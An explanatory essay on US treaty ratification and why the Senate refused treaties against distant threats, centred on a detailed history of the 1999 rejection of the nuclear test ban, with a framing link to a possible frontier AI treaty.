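# Why legislatures refused treaties against distant threats, and what that suggests for a frontier AI treaty

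## How treaties are ratified, and what makes a threat distant

A treaty is a binding agreement between states. In most democracies, the legislature must approve a major treaty that the government has signed before the country takes on its obligations, and legislatures sometimes refuse. Several refusals have involved treaties that require a country to accept a definite burden now to reduce a danger that is uncertain or years away. The US Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999. In 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution against the sort of climate agreement that became the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never joined. People still disagree about whether the senators were wrong in either case.

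This history is relevant to proposals for a treaty to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Such a treaty would require its members to give something up immediately, while much of the harm it was meant to prevent would come later.

### From negotiation to entry into force

Under international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title. American usage is narrower. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study for the Senate, uses the word only for agreements that the president makes with "advice and consent", the Constitution's phrase for the Senate's approval.

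The president chooses and instructs the negotiators, then decides whether to sign the treaty they negotiate. Signing ends the negotiations but does not yet bind the country. The president next sends the text to the Senate, which refers all treaties to the Committee on Foreign Relations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the committee can send a treaty to the full Senate with a favorable report, an unfavorable one or no recommendation, or it can decline to act. If the treaty reaches the floor, senators vote on a "resolution of ratification", which, if passed, allows the president to ratify the treaty.

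Only the president can ratify a U.S. treaty, though people often say that the Senate does. In the U.S. Senate's interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process*, Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, calls the Senate's consent necessary but not sufficient, because the president may still decide not to ratify. To ratify a treaty, the president signs an instrument of ratification. If the treaty is between two countries, they exchange these instruments, while the parties to a larger treaty deposit them with a custodian such as the United Nations.

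A treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, once enough states have ratified it. Some treaties also name particular states that must ratify, so one legislature's refusal can hold up the treaty for everybody. The test ban names 44 such states. By 2015, 183 countries had ratified it, but only 36 of the 44 had done so, according to *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf 2015).

The Senate can also approve a treaty with conditions. Some conditions only state how the Senate reads a clause, while reservations change what the United States owes, and the other party must accept them. A simple majority is enough to attach any of these, so opponents who cannot defeat a treaty outright can try to add terms that the president or the other country will reject. The Congressional Research Service cites income tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil from the 1960s that never took effect because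 of such terms. More often the president accepts the conditions and ratifies the treaty, and conditions have sometimes saved treaties that would otherwise have failed.

### Two-thirds, and then another vote

The resolution of ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 are present, that means 67, so 34 can block a treaty. When the Senate voted in December 2012 on the UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, 99 senators were present, and PolitiFact's *38 Republicans vote against ratification, but treaty could get another vote* puts the number needed at 66. The Senate Democrats' *Roll Call Vote on Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification* gives the result as 61 to 38, five votes short. The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, also won a majority but fell short in March 1920, with 49 senators in favor,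 35 against and 56 needed.

Some treaties become domestic law as soon as they enter into force, but others need enabling legislation, the ordinary statutes (and often the money) that carry a treaty out. This legislation must pass the House of Representatives as well as the Senate. Senators can block a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, unless 60 of them vote to end it. Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, count this as a second supermajority hurdle for any treaty that requires a big change in domestic policy. A climate treaty would need 67 senators to approve it and perhaps 60 to end debate on the law that puts a price on carbon. A simple majority of the House, which has no vote on the treaty itself, can stop that law.

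### Voted down, shelved or never sent

The Senate almost never votes a treaty down. The National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*, a short exhibit note, lists 1,523 treaties approved and 21 rejected up to 1999, a rejection rate of about 1.4 percent. The disabilities convention brought the number of rejections to 22, the same figure Woolf reports from one analyst's tally. Some of these rejections were not final, because a senator can enter a motion to reconsider, which keeps a defeated treaty technically alive and returns it to the committee, as happened to the test ban in 1999. Leaving such cases out, the Congressional Research Service found only three definitive rejections between Versailles and 2001.

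Senators block treaties more often by holding them in committee than by voting them down. Woolf reports a tally of 108 treaties blocked without a vote, about five for every one rejected. Holding a treaty in committee draws less attention and spares senators an embarrassing vote. Unlike a bill, which dies when a Congress ends, a treaty stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or send it back. President Nixon submitted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets international rules for treaties, in 1971, and thirty years later the United States still had not ratified it.

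The president can also keep a treaty from reaching a Senate vote. Occasionally a president signs a treaty and never submits it, as Bill Clinton did with the Kyoto Protocol, or submits it and later withdraws it. Jimmy Carter signed the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) with the Soviet Union in June 1979, probably without the votes to get it approved, and withdrew it from consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December. Its limits still had some effect, because Ronald Reagan, who had opposed the treaty, pledged not to undercut them, a policy that lasted until 1985.

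Presidents can also avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which still binds the country under international law. Some executive agreements rest on the president's own powers, and others on an ordinary act of Congress. The Senate rejected a treaty with Canada on a St. Lawrence waterway in the 1930s, and Congress later approved the St. Lawrence Seaway by legislation.

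The count of 22 understates the Senate's influence because it leaves out treaties that presidents withheld and treaties that negotiators weakened in advance. In arms control, the United States signed around 20 agreements affecting its weapons or military activities over the 60 years to 2015. Woolf finds that the Senate voted against one of them, the test ban, and held no vote on three others when it would likely have rejected them. It later approved two of those three.

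### The two-level game

Most scholars now discuss treaty ratification in terms supplied by the political scientist Robert Putnam. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes a national leader playing at two tables at once. The leader bargains with foreign governments at one table, and with the legislators, parties, agencies and interest groups whose approval the deal will need at the other. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other.

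The central idea is the win-set, meaning all the international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote is yes or no because all parties must approve the same text, and a legislature that changes it has in effect rejected it unless the other parties agree to the change. Legislators are therefore choosing between the treaty and no treaty, even if they would prefer a different version. A deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap.

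Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise it could keep because doing so benefits it, from involuntary defection, in which a government cannot get a deal it signed in good faith approved at home. One of his examples of involuntary defection is the American Selling Price, a customs rule that US negotiators agreed to abolish in the trade talks of the 1960s but Congress kept. The risk of such failures makes other countries warier of American signatures, and they may ask for more in return. A small win-set can also help a negotiator. During the Panama Canal talks, the Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty, which gave him a good reason not to concede more.

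An example with invented numbers shows why a supermajority rule shrinks the win-set. Suppose the only thing in dispute is how much a treaty will cost the United States. One senator will accept a cost of up to $1 billion, the next up to $2 billion, and so on to the hundredth, who will accept $100 billion. Under a simple majority the treaty needs 51 votes, so it can pass if it costs up to $50 billion. Under the two-thirds rule it needs 67, so it can pass only if it costs $34 billion or less. If the other countries will not sign unless the United States takes on $40 billion, the treaty can be ratified under a majority rule but not under a two-thirds rule.

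The rule is the same for every treaty, however, so it cannot by itself explain why the Senate approved one and refused another. For that, Putnam looks to what the people at the domestic table want. He proposes that the less they lose by having no agreement, the smaller the win-set. When a danger is distant, having no agreement seems to do little harm. If every senator in the example cared half as much about the danger, and so accepted half the cost, the most expensive treaty that could get 67 votes would cost $17 billion. Putnam adds that where costs or benefits are concentrated, the people most affected will have special influence on the decision. A treaty against a distant danger tends to hurt identifiable groups today, such as a weapons laboratory or a coal state, and to benefit people who are scattered or not yet born.

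The theory has a gap, because it implies that negotiators who knew exactly what their legislatures would accept would never sign a treaty that was bound to fail. Putnam concedes this in a footnote, and Hovi and colleagues treat Kyoto as a departure from the theory, since the Senate had announced its terms five months before the conference. So when a signed treaty fails, the explanation also has to cover why anyone signed it. Either the negotiators misjudged the legislature or they had some other reason to sign.

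### What "distant" means

A distant threat is a danger that legislators see as far off, unlikely, or likely to fall on other people. Threats are often distant in some of these ways but not others. Rising seas are close to certain but slow. A nuclear war could start today but probably will not. A famine abroad may be certain and immediate, and still seem remote to a senator whose voters will never feel it.

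Economists have a standard way of putting the three on one scale. Money invested today grows, so a loss in the future counts for less than the same loss now. If *L* is the loss, *t* the number of years until it comes, *r* the yearly discount rate, *p* the probability that it happens and *s* the share that falls on the country doing the sum, the value today of avoiding it is

*p* × *s* × *L* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

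At a discount rate of 7%, a loss of $1 trillion in 50 years is equivalent to a loss of about $34 billion today, because $34 billion invested at 7% would grow to $1 trillion in that time. At 2%, it is equivalent to about $372 billion. If the chance of the loss is only 10%, each figure falls to a tenth. If the country also counts only the quarter of the damage it expects to bear, each falls by a further three-quarters.

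| Discount rate | Certain loss | 10% chance of it | 10% chance, counting only the quarter that falls at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $34 billion | $3.4 billion | $0.85 billion |
| 2% | $372 billion | $37 billion | $9.3 billion |

Now imagine a treaty that would remove this danger entirely for $10 billion, payable at once. With a 10% chance of the loss and all the damage counted, it is a bargain at 2% and a waste of money at 7%. Count only the damage at home and it fails at both rates, though narrowly at 2%. Nothing about the danger has changed between these verdicts. Two legislators who agree on every fact about a threat can vote opposite ways and both have the arithmetic right, because they differ over the rate or over whose losses matter. (Most treaties only reduce a danger, too. One that cut the chance from 10% to 5% would be worth half as much.)

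Few senators do this calculation, and it would be a mistake to read their votes as if they had. But the calculation shows how quickly distance can shrink a very large harm to less than the cost of preventing it, without anyone being stupid or careless.

The method works much less well for a loss with no recovery, of which human extinction is the extreme case. Discounting makes sense when people can set money aside and use it later to repair the damage or compensate the victims, but after extinction nobody would be left to do the repairs or be compensated. There is also no obvious figure to use for *L*. A modest one seems absurd, while an enormous one lets the tiniest probability outweigh every other use of public money, so the answer depends almost wholly on a guess. Extinction is also unusual among distant threats because it would kill every senator's constituents, though it may be remote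 in time and probability.

### Remoteness or its companions

The Senate has also rejected treaties for reasons unrelated to distant threats. Besides the test ban, the treaties it has voted down since 1920 include one on general relations with Turkey, the waterway agreement with Canada, two aviation protocols and the disabilities convention. None of these required the country to take on a burden now to guard against a distant danger.

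Those other reasons also appear in cases involving distant threats, which makes it hard to tell how much distance contributed to the refusals. The test ban and Kyoto both dealt with dangers that many senators thought remote, but in both cases a Democratic president signed the treaty while Republicans held the Senate majority. Critics also said that cheating on the test ban might go undetected and that Kyoto exempted China and India. Either objection might have defeated a treaty against a danger expected within a year. Distance depends on how legislators saw the danger, but calling a threat distant because they refused to act on it makes the explanation circular. The fair test is how far off the danger looked before the vote, to both supporters and opponents.

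If legislatures refused these treaties because the threats were remote, they should also have refused inexpensive, easily checked treaties that bound rivals and addressed equally remote threats. If they ratified some of those, the more likely explanation is a problem that accompanied remoteness, such as high cost, difficulty of checking compliance, or rivals that weren't bound.

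## How the US Senate came to reject the nuclear test ban in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty permanently bans its members from setting off any nuclear explosion, however small. It also provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and inspections of suspicious sites. President Bill Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992, but ratification would have taken away its freedom to start again. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, twelve days after its leaders agreed to hold a vote.

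### Two years in committee

The treaty went to the Foreign Relations Committee, whose chairman, the North Carolina Republican Jesse Helms, opposed it. In January 1998 Helms told Clinton that the committee would not consider the test ban until the president had submitted two other agreements that Helms also opposed, the Kyoto Protocol and a set of changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 pact that limited missile defenses.

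Clinton could not easily meet these demands. His staff planned to send the Senate the missile-defense changes once the Russian parliament had ratified START II, a treaty cutting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, but the parliament did not act. Kyoto had no chance of ratification after the 95–0 vote. The test ban therefore sat in committee for two years without a hearing of its own. Daryl Kimball, who ran a coalition of 17 groups campaigning for the treaty, argues in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that the delay led people on both sides to put off their preparations, since few of them expected a vote.

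### Kyl's quiet count and Dorgan's public campaign

The staff of Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who opposed the treaty, were meeting about it as early as February 1999, according to Dunlop and du Preez in *The United States and the CTBT*, a 2009 retrospective on the vote. That spring Kyl and a few colleagues began sounding out likely Republican allies, avoiding anyone who might reveal the effort. They compiled briefing books and arranged for former defense secretaries and weapons scientists to call senators who were leaning against the treaty. James Schlesinger, who had run both the Defense and the Energy departments, was especially persuasive. Trent Lott of Mississippi, the Republican majority leader, later credited a talk by Schlesinger with settling his own opposition. By 14 September Kyl had 34 votes, enough to block the treaty, and by the end of the month he had 42.

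Byron Dorgan, a North Dakota Democrat, publicly pushed for the treaty's approval. On 20 July all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter asking Helms for hearings. Helms replied that since Dorgan cared so much about prompt action on treaties, he might ask the president to send the Senate the Kyoto Protocol and the changes to the missile-defense treaty. In September Dorgan threatened to sit on the Senate floor "like a potted plant" and object to routine business until the treaty got a debate. Lott warned him that senators might defeat the treaty if they took it up too soon. Lott had been consulting with Kyl by then, so his warning nearly revealed what the treaty's opponents were planning.

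The Democrats did not take it as one, because they did not know what Kyl was doing. *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999) recounts that the treaty's supporters believed 20 to 25 senators were undecided and that they needed to win about 15 of them. To reach 67, they must have already counted on about 52 votes. Adding Kyl's 42 leaves only about six senators undecided, so one of the two counts was badly wrong.

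### The deal of 1 October

Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, set off the final round in late September with a plan to offer a non-binding resolution calling for hearings that fall and a vote on the treaty by 31 March 2000. Sandy Berger, Clinton's national security adviser, had discussed the plan with Democratic leaders on 22 September, and they judged it unlikely that Lott would respond by calling a snap vote. When Biden showed Lott the text, Lott replied that he would happily schedule a vote on the treaty itself. Kyl and his allies expected the Democrats to grow suspicious at this point, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*, which tells the story from the Republican side. The Democrats asked for more time to debate.

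Lott first offered ten hours of debate and a vote by 7 October. The Democrats turned this down, bargained, and accepted a second offer on Friday, 1 October. The second offer was a unanimous consent agreement, which sets a special timetable for a piece of Senate business. Any senator can block such an agreement by objecting, and once it is made, any senator can block changes to it.

The agreement is printed in the Congressional Record (1999), the official transcript of the Senate's debates. It took the treaty out of Helms's committee, opened debate on 8 October and gave senators 14 hours to debate the treaty itself. Lott and the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, could each offer one amendment, with four hours of debate on each. Nobody could offer any other amendment, reservation or condition, and the vote would follow.

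The limit on amendments probably hurt the treaty more than the limit on time. Two years earlier, the White House and Republican leaders had won over doubtful senators by attaching about two dozen conditions to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Daschle had to use his one amendment for six safeguards that Clinton had already promised, including a commitment to leave the treaty if the country could no longer vouch for its warheads without testing. He therefore had nothing to offer senators with other concerns.

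On the day of the vote, both parties read figures into the Congressional Record to argue over whether the Senate had given the treaty a fair hearing, with Daschle counting in days and Helms in hours.

| Treaty, and year of the Senate vote | Foreign Relations hearings, in days (Daschle) | Floor debate, in days (Daschle) | Floor debate, in hours (Helms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | 8 | 18 | – |
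| Intermediate-range missiles, 1988 | 23 | 9 | – |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1991 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| START I, 1992 | 19 | 5 | 9.5 |
| START II, 1996 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Chemical weapons, 1997 | 14 | 3 | 18 |
| Test ban, 1999 | 1 | – | 22 (scheduled) |

Helms added that three committees had held a total of seven hearings on the test ban. By his numbers, the Senate did set aside more floor time for it than for several treaties it approved. But undecided senators learn about a treaty from hearings, and most of the hearings on the test ban took place in the week before the debate. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican with a long record of supporting arms control, said during the debate that many senators knew little about the treaty. Even on the national security committees, he said, it had been a marginal concern for members.

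Daschle called the procedure unfair and dangerous even as he agreed to it. White House staff had advised him to refuse because they thought two weeks was too short to negotiate anything with the Republicans. But Democrats expected that if they refused, the treaty would not come up again until mid-2001 at the earliest, which foreign governments might see as little different from a rejection. Biden compared the choice to dying with or without the world knowing "who killed you". Another reason Daschle accepted was that his party had spent the summer demanding a vote and would have looked foolish turning one down.

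Given what Democrats believed about the undecided senators, gambling on a vote made some sense. They hoped Lott would be reasonable, as he had been over chemical weapons, and that Republicans who had privately promised to oppose the test ban would hesitate to do so in public. Most Democrats thought the treaty would win a majority even if it fell short of two-thirds, and that they could then use the issue in the 2000 election. Several also wanted to force Clinton to start campaigning for the treaty.

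### The attempts to postpone

The plan failed within four days. At a White House dinner on Tuesday, 5 October, senators from both parties told Clinton that he would lose. By the end of the first day of debate, Lugar, John Warner, Pete Domenici and Chuck Hagel, the Republicans whom the treaty's supporters most needed, had all publicly opposed it. Dannheisser (1999) reported that day in *Key Senators Seek Agreement to Put Off CTBT Ratification Vote* that both sides expected the treaty to fail. Administration officials kept lobbying for the treaty while they and the Democratic leaders tried to get the vote called off.

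Lott would delay the vote only if Clinton asked in writing and promised not to bring the treaty back during the remaining 15 months of his presidency. Clinton made the written request on 11 October. In his letter, reproduced in *Clinton Asks Senate to Postpone the Vote on CTBT October 12* (International Information Programs, 1999), he acknowledged that many senators had "honest disagreements" with the treaty.

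Clinton refused the second condition. India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and he wanted to be able to return to the Senate if another crisis broke out. Kimball adds a legal reason. Under a rule of international law that the United States accepts, a country that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A written promise to shelve the test ban could have weakened that obligation. Helms had the same rule in mind when he insisted on a vote. He argued that unless the Senate rejected the treaty, the United States would in effect be bound by it, and the next president would not be free to set his own policy.

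Meanwhile Warner and the New York Democrat Daniel Patrick Moynihan gathered signatures for a letter asking the Senate leaders to put off the vote until the next Congress, which would begin in 2001. Sixty-two senators signed it, 38 Democrats and 24 Republicans. Daschle offered Lott a pledge not to bring the treaty back before then except in extraordinary circumstances, and on 12 October the two appeared to have a deal.

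But changing the agreement of 1 October needed the consent of all 100 senators. Kyl, Helms, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith told Lott they would object, and Inhofe stayed in the chamber throughout the debate so that he could object to any change. Smith said there was "no conservative victory in" a postponement, because it would let the White House claim that it had saved the treaty and go on blaming Republicans for holding it up.

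The Senate could still have put off the vote on the treaty without unanimous agreement. It had set the treaty aside on 13 October to pass an agriculture spending bill, and returning to it required a majority vote. Lott moved to return to the treaty, and the motion passed 55 to 45, according to the Congressional Record. If five of the 24 Republicans who had signed the letter had joined the 45 Democrats, the motion would have failed on a tie. Instead, every Republican voted for it, including the four who would vote for the treaty a few hours later. Warner, who had organized the letter, explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their own leader.

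In the final vote that evening, 48 senators supported the treaty and 51 opposed it. It fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed and also missed the simple majority that Democrats had expected. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* lists 44 Democrats in favor, along with four Republicans: John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter. Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a Democrat who thought the Senate had failed in its duty to consider the treaty properly, answered "present". Clinton announced that the United States would continue its moratorium on testing, which the treaty would have made permanent.

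### Why the polls changed nothing

A national poll in June 1999 found that 82% of Americans, and 80% of Republicans, wanted the Senate to approve the treaty. In Helms's state the figure was 75%. Other estimates of national support ranged from 70% to 80%. Kimball's coalition publicized the 82% figure, but the treaty's opponents did not seriously dispute that most people favored a test ban.

They did dispute what the number meant. Helms told the Senate that Americans generally favor treaties their president has signed, and he cited a 1998 University of New Mexico poll in which 54% thought it important that the country be able to conduct test explosions if a problem developed with its weapons, while 15.5% did not. The two polls are compatible, because people who know little about a treaty can support it and also support keeping an option it would take away. Their answers depend on which question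 the pollster asks. Support was also lower once people had a real event to judge. In a poll soon after the vote, 47% called the rejection a bad thing, 26% called it a good thing, and the rest chose neither or had no opinion.

The day after the vote, at a press conference recorded in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, the policy scholar John Steinbruner said the American people had "gone to sleep" on the question. He said they did not see nuclear weapons as an imminent danger, and he thought they were wrong. Of everything written about the vote, this is the clearest claim that the threat's distance helped defeat the treaty. It explains how a senator could safely ignore the four voters in five who supported the treaty, since few of them would remember the vote at the next election. The senator would hear more from the remaining fifth. Conservative broadcasters and members of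 Congress had told Republican activists that the treaty threatened American security, and those activists gave the party its money and volunteers.

The polls did influence tactics. Republican leaders worried that a long public debate would turn shallow support for the treaty into pressure on senators, and that was one reason they held the vote within two weeks. They also bet that voters would soon forget the vote. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president, made the treaty the subject of his first television advertisement, but other issues decided the 2000 election, and senators suffered little political damage for their votes.

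### A campaign without a Republican sponsor

A president can make the public pay attention to a treaty, but Clinton started late. Berger called the test ban one of the president's top priorities in January 1998, though the national security staff concentrated that year on getting the Senate to approve new NATO members. The administration then had to deal with Clinton's impeachment over the Monica Lewinsky affair, the war in Kosovo, and allegations of spying at the weapons laboratories. Clinton had appointed a coordinator to run the NATO campaign across the government. Groups supporting the test ban wrote to him four times between 1997 and 1999 asking for a similar effort, but he did not appoint anyone.

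Clinton also did not recruit a senior Republican senator to argue for the treaty in the party's private meetings. Michael Lubell, public affairs director of the American Physical Society, complained that the White House had avoided courting Warner, Domenici and Lugar for more than two years. Some White House staff defended the quiet approach because they thought public attacks would make it harder to bargain with Republicans over conditions, as they had bargained over the chemical weapons treaty. That was reasonable while bargaining was possible, but the deal of 1 October ruled it out. Once Clinton began campaigning, he had the support of generals, Nobel laureates and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, but no Republican sponsor to take their case to undecided colleagues.

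Opponents made the same complaint. The Ashbrook Center's *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* contrasts Clinton with Woodrow Wilson, who damaged his health touring the country to promote the Treaty of Versailles. The Senate rejected that treaty too, which weakens the comparison as a criticism of Clinton.

Even a better campaign for the treaty would have had almost no chance if it began in October 1999, as Dunlop and du Preez also conclude. Twenty of the 51 senators who voted no had signed the letter asking for a delay. If all twenty had voted yes, the treaty would have received 68 votes, one more than it needed. But the twenty included firm conservatives such as Jeff Sessions and Rick Santorum. If every senator who pledged a vote to Kyl kept the promise, at least eleven of the twenty had already committed to voting no. A campaign that began in 1998, before Kyl started counting votes, might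 have had a better chance. John Isaacs, a veteran arms control lobbyist, thought that even six more weeks of campaigning by the president could have been enough, though he admitted that nothing would have worked if the Republicans were determined to unite against the treaty.

### Partisanship or substance

Clinton called the vote partisan politics of the worst kind and saw it as a sign of a new isolationism. Isaacs described the debate as "three parts politics for every one part substance". Kimball suspected that the vote had more to do with senators' opinion of Clinton after the Lewinsky affair than with their views on nuclear testing. *Washington Post* and *New York Times* editorials quoted in The Nation's *The Unthinkable* also blamed party interest.

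Lott replied that the vote "was not about politics". In his view, the Senate had done the quality control the Constitution expects of it and found that the treaty could not be verified and might weaken the American arsenal. In *The Real Story*, Kyl (1999) mocked the search for hidden motives with a remark often attributed to Freud, that sometimes a cigar is just a cigar. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (1999) called the press accounts comical and praised Republicans for rejecting what its author regarded as a step toward American disarmament. Opponents could also point to Lugar and Olympia Snowe, who could not plausibly be called isolationists.

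The two votes on 13 October help to separate these claims. Party loyalty explains the first one well. Twenty-four Republicans had said in writing that they wanted a delay, yet all 24 voted for a motion whose failure would have given them one. Their opinion of the treaty cannot explain that, because the motion concerned only timing. The second vote is harder to attribute to party alone. Warner and Lugar had said when they signed the letter that they would oppose the treaty if it came to a vote, so they did not need pressure from Lott to vote no. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, had also asked for a postponement, and when he didn't get one he advised senators to reject the treaty.

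The political scientist Terry Deibel concluded in 2002 that both sides were partly right, and that politics and substance had influenced each other. Because the administration had chosen a permanent ban on all tests, senators who accepted it would have to feel nearly certain about matters that were uncertain at best, such as how well the country could maintain untested warheads and detect cheating decades later. Months of hearings and some negotiated conditions might have made doubtful senators comfortable with the risk, but Republican opponents used their control of the calendar to deny them that time. Deibel also faulted activists in both parties for pushing their leaders into tactics that few senators wanted.

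His account also explains why the distance of the nuclear danger did not simply favor one side. Warner said his main concern was whether an adversary would doubt American weapons "a decade hence", or 15 years out. So the treaty's opponents were also worried about a remote danger, and they gave it more weight than the remote danger of more countries acquiring the bomb. Lott said explicitly that senators had to be sure of their own weapons before they discussed what the treaty would mean for Pakistan, India or North Korea.

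Clinton's negotiators could have sought a weaker ban. Early in the talks the United States had wanted an easy exit after ten years and permission for some very small tests, but it gave up both under pressure from other governments. Helms said that if the administration had sought the Senate's advice before signing, it would have known that a permanent ban on all tests would lose. Deibel agreed that it should have sought a weaker ban, but recognized that such a ban would have been harder to negotiate and less useful. Thomas Graham, who led the Lawyers Alliance for World Security, recalled at the same press conference that countries without nuclear weapons had said they would accept the ten-year proposal if their own promise never to build the bomb also lasted only ten years. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets may not have overlapped, meaning that the rest of the world might not have signed any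 test ban that 67 senators would approve.

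## The arguments over the test ban, and how their predictions fared

Supporters of the test ban said it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and hold back their improvement. A country can build a simple bomb without testing it, but it can't be very sure that a more advanced one will work. In *Text: Cohen Testimony on Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Clinton's defense secretary, William Cohen, argued that a ban would deny new nuclear powers a tool they need to trust their designs. This benefit lay in the future and was spread across the whole world. In *The President's Radio Address* (1999), broadcast four days before the vote, Clinton asked Americans to imagine more and more countries obtaining nuclear weapons, and said this might be the greatest threat to their children's future.

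Opponents replied that nobody could trust American warheads forever without testing them, that other countries would cheat with explosions too small to detect, and that signing the treaty would not stop a government determined to have nuclear weapons. Lugar made all these points in *Lugar Opposes Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). He had fought for five earlier arms treaties, including the ban on chemical weapons.

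Opponents argued that the treaty was a poor answer to the spread of nuclear weapons, though few called that threat imaginary or too remote to worry about. Lugar named North Korea, Iraq, Iran, India and Pakistan as the countries the treaty's supporters most wanted to influence, and observed that international norms had not persuaded any of them. A new nuclear power would usually have to break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most countries promise not to acquire the bomb, before it had anything to test. Lugar could not see why a government that had broken that promise would keep a second one. He also feared that a weak treaty would make people cynical about arms control. According to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), Republicans who had voted no said afterward that they still supported the treaty's goals and the moratorium on testing.

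### Maintaining warheads without exploding them

American laboratories used to design, test and then produce a weapon. When testing stopped, the government replaced this sequence with a program called stockpile stewardship. John Browne, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the new sequence as surveillance, evaluation and response in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999).

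Surveillance means inspecting the weapons for defects. Browne said that each year's inspections found at least one problem that might need attention in every type of weapon. Some problems came from age and others from manufacturing mistakes.

Scientists then assess whether the defect matters. They simulate the weapon on supercomputers and compare the results with records from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests. They also X-ray mock weapons as ordinary explosives crush them, and in Nevada they shock plutonium in "subcritical" experiments, which cannot sustain a chain reaction.

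If the defect matters, the weapons plants replace or rebuild the parts. They finished the first refurbished W87, a missile warhead, in February 1999. Each year the laboratory directors also report whether they have found any problem that only a nuclear test could settle, and the secretaries of defense and energy send a certification to the president. By October 1999 the laboratories had been through this process four times without asking for a test.

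The weapons would grow much older than their designers had intended. Browne explained that the plastic in a warhead's explosives migrates over time, as it does in a car's dashboard, and can leave cracks. Nobody knew how the plutonium cores would age. They might fail one by one, leaving time to replace them, or many might fail within a short period. Browne expected the full set of machines and computer programs to be ready only in the middle of the next decade. By then many of the scientists who had worked on real tests, the people best able to check the new tools' results, would have retired.

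### What the laboratory directors told the Senate

The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999, six days before the vote. They were more guarded than in February 1998, when they had told Clinton they were confident that stewardship would maintain the deterrent without testing. International Information Programs reprinted that earlier statement among its endorsements of the treaty.

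Bruce Tarter of the Livermore laboratory, in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1999), gave a well-supported stewardship program an "excellent chance" of success but said it was not a sure thing. Browne was also confident, provided the government fully funded the program, but budget shortfalls and a growing list of defects were lowering his confidence each year. Paul Robinson of the Sandia laboratory, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, was the most doubtful. He said in *Statement of C. Paul Robinson* (1999) that nobody could guarantee that stewardship would succeed, or even that anyone could prove it had.

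Robinson complained that some officials had cited the directors' support without mentioning its conditions. In 1995 the White House had asked the directors what it would take to get them "on-board", and their answers became Clinton's six safeguards. The directors cared most about the sixth, the promise to leave the treaty if stewardship failed. Robinson doubted that the other safeguards would last. He said that after the 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, the budget for staying ready to resume them had fallen by about half each year.

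All three directors said that the weapons worked and that stewardship was the right program, but none would promise that the program would work forever. Supporters and opponents could therefore both quote them accurately. Their testimony could settle the matter only for a senator who had already decided how much doubt was acceptable.

### How the world would detect a test

The managers of the treaty's monitoring network now count 337 facilities, made up of 321 stations and 16 laboratories that analyze radioactive samples. Seismic stations record shock waves in the ground, underwater sensors record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

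When a country explodes a device underground, seismic stations in several countries record the waves and send their data to a center in Vienna, where analysts use the differences in arrival time to work out where and when the event happened. The shape of the signal helps them tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the rock outward and produces strong compression waves, while an earthquake usually produces more sideways shaking because blocks of rock slide past each other. Within hours the center sends its first results to every country that has signed the treaty. A chemical explosion can produce the same waves as a nuclear one, so the firmest proof comes from radioactive gas, which may take days to reach a station or may never escape.

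Once the treaty was in force, any member could also ask for inspectors to visit the site. Lugar thought this was weak because 30 of the executive council's 51 members would have to approve each visit, and a country could place up to 50 square kilometers off limits. Under the chemical weapons treaty, which he supported, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. Robinson doubted that any government would let inspectors catch it "red-handed" and thought it would more likely claim that the site was too dangerous to enter.

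The treaty's negotiators had informally aimed for a network that could detect an unconcealed explosion of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. Lugar estimated that the United States could detect only tests of a few kilotons or more. A country could also muffle the shock by setting off its device in a large cavity, a method called decoupling. Robinson accepted that the network, together with American intelligence, would be impressive, but he said nobody could ever verify a limit of zero.

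Robinson had seen senators overcome a similar objection. Two earlier treaties with the Soviet Union, signed in 1974 and 1976, limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons but stayed unratified for years because of doubts about verification. He led the American team that negotiated stronger inspection rules, and in 1990 the Senate approved both treaties unanimously. But those treaties still allowed the United States to test, and an explosion of 150 kilotons is far easier to measure than one of a few tons.

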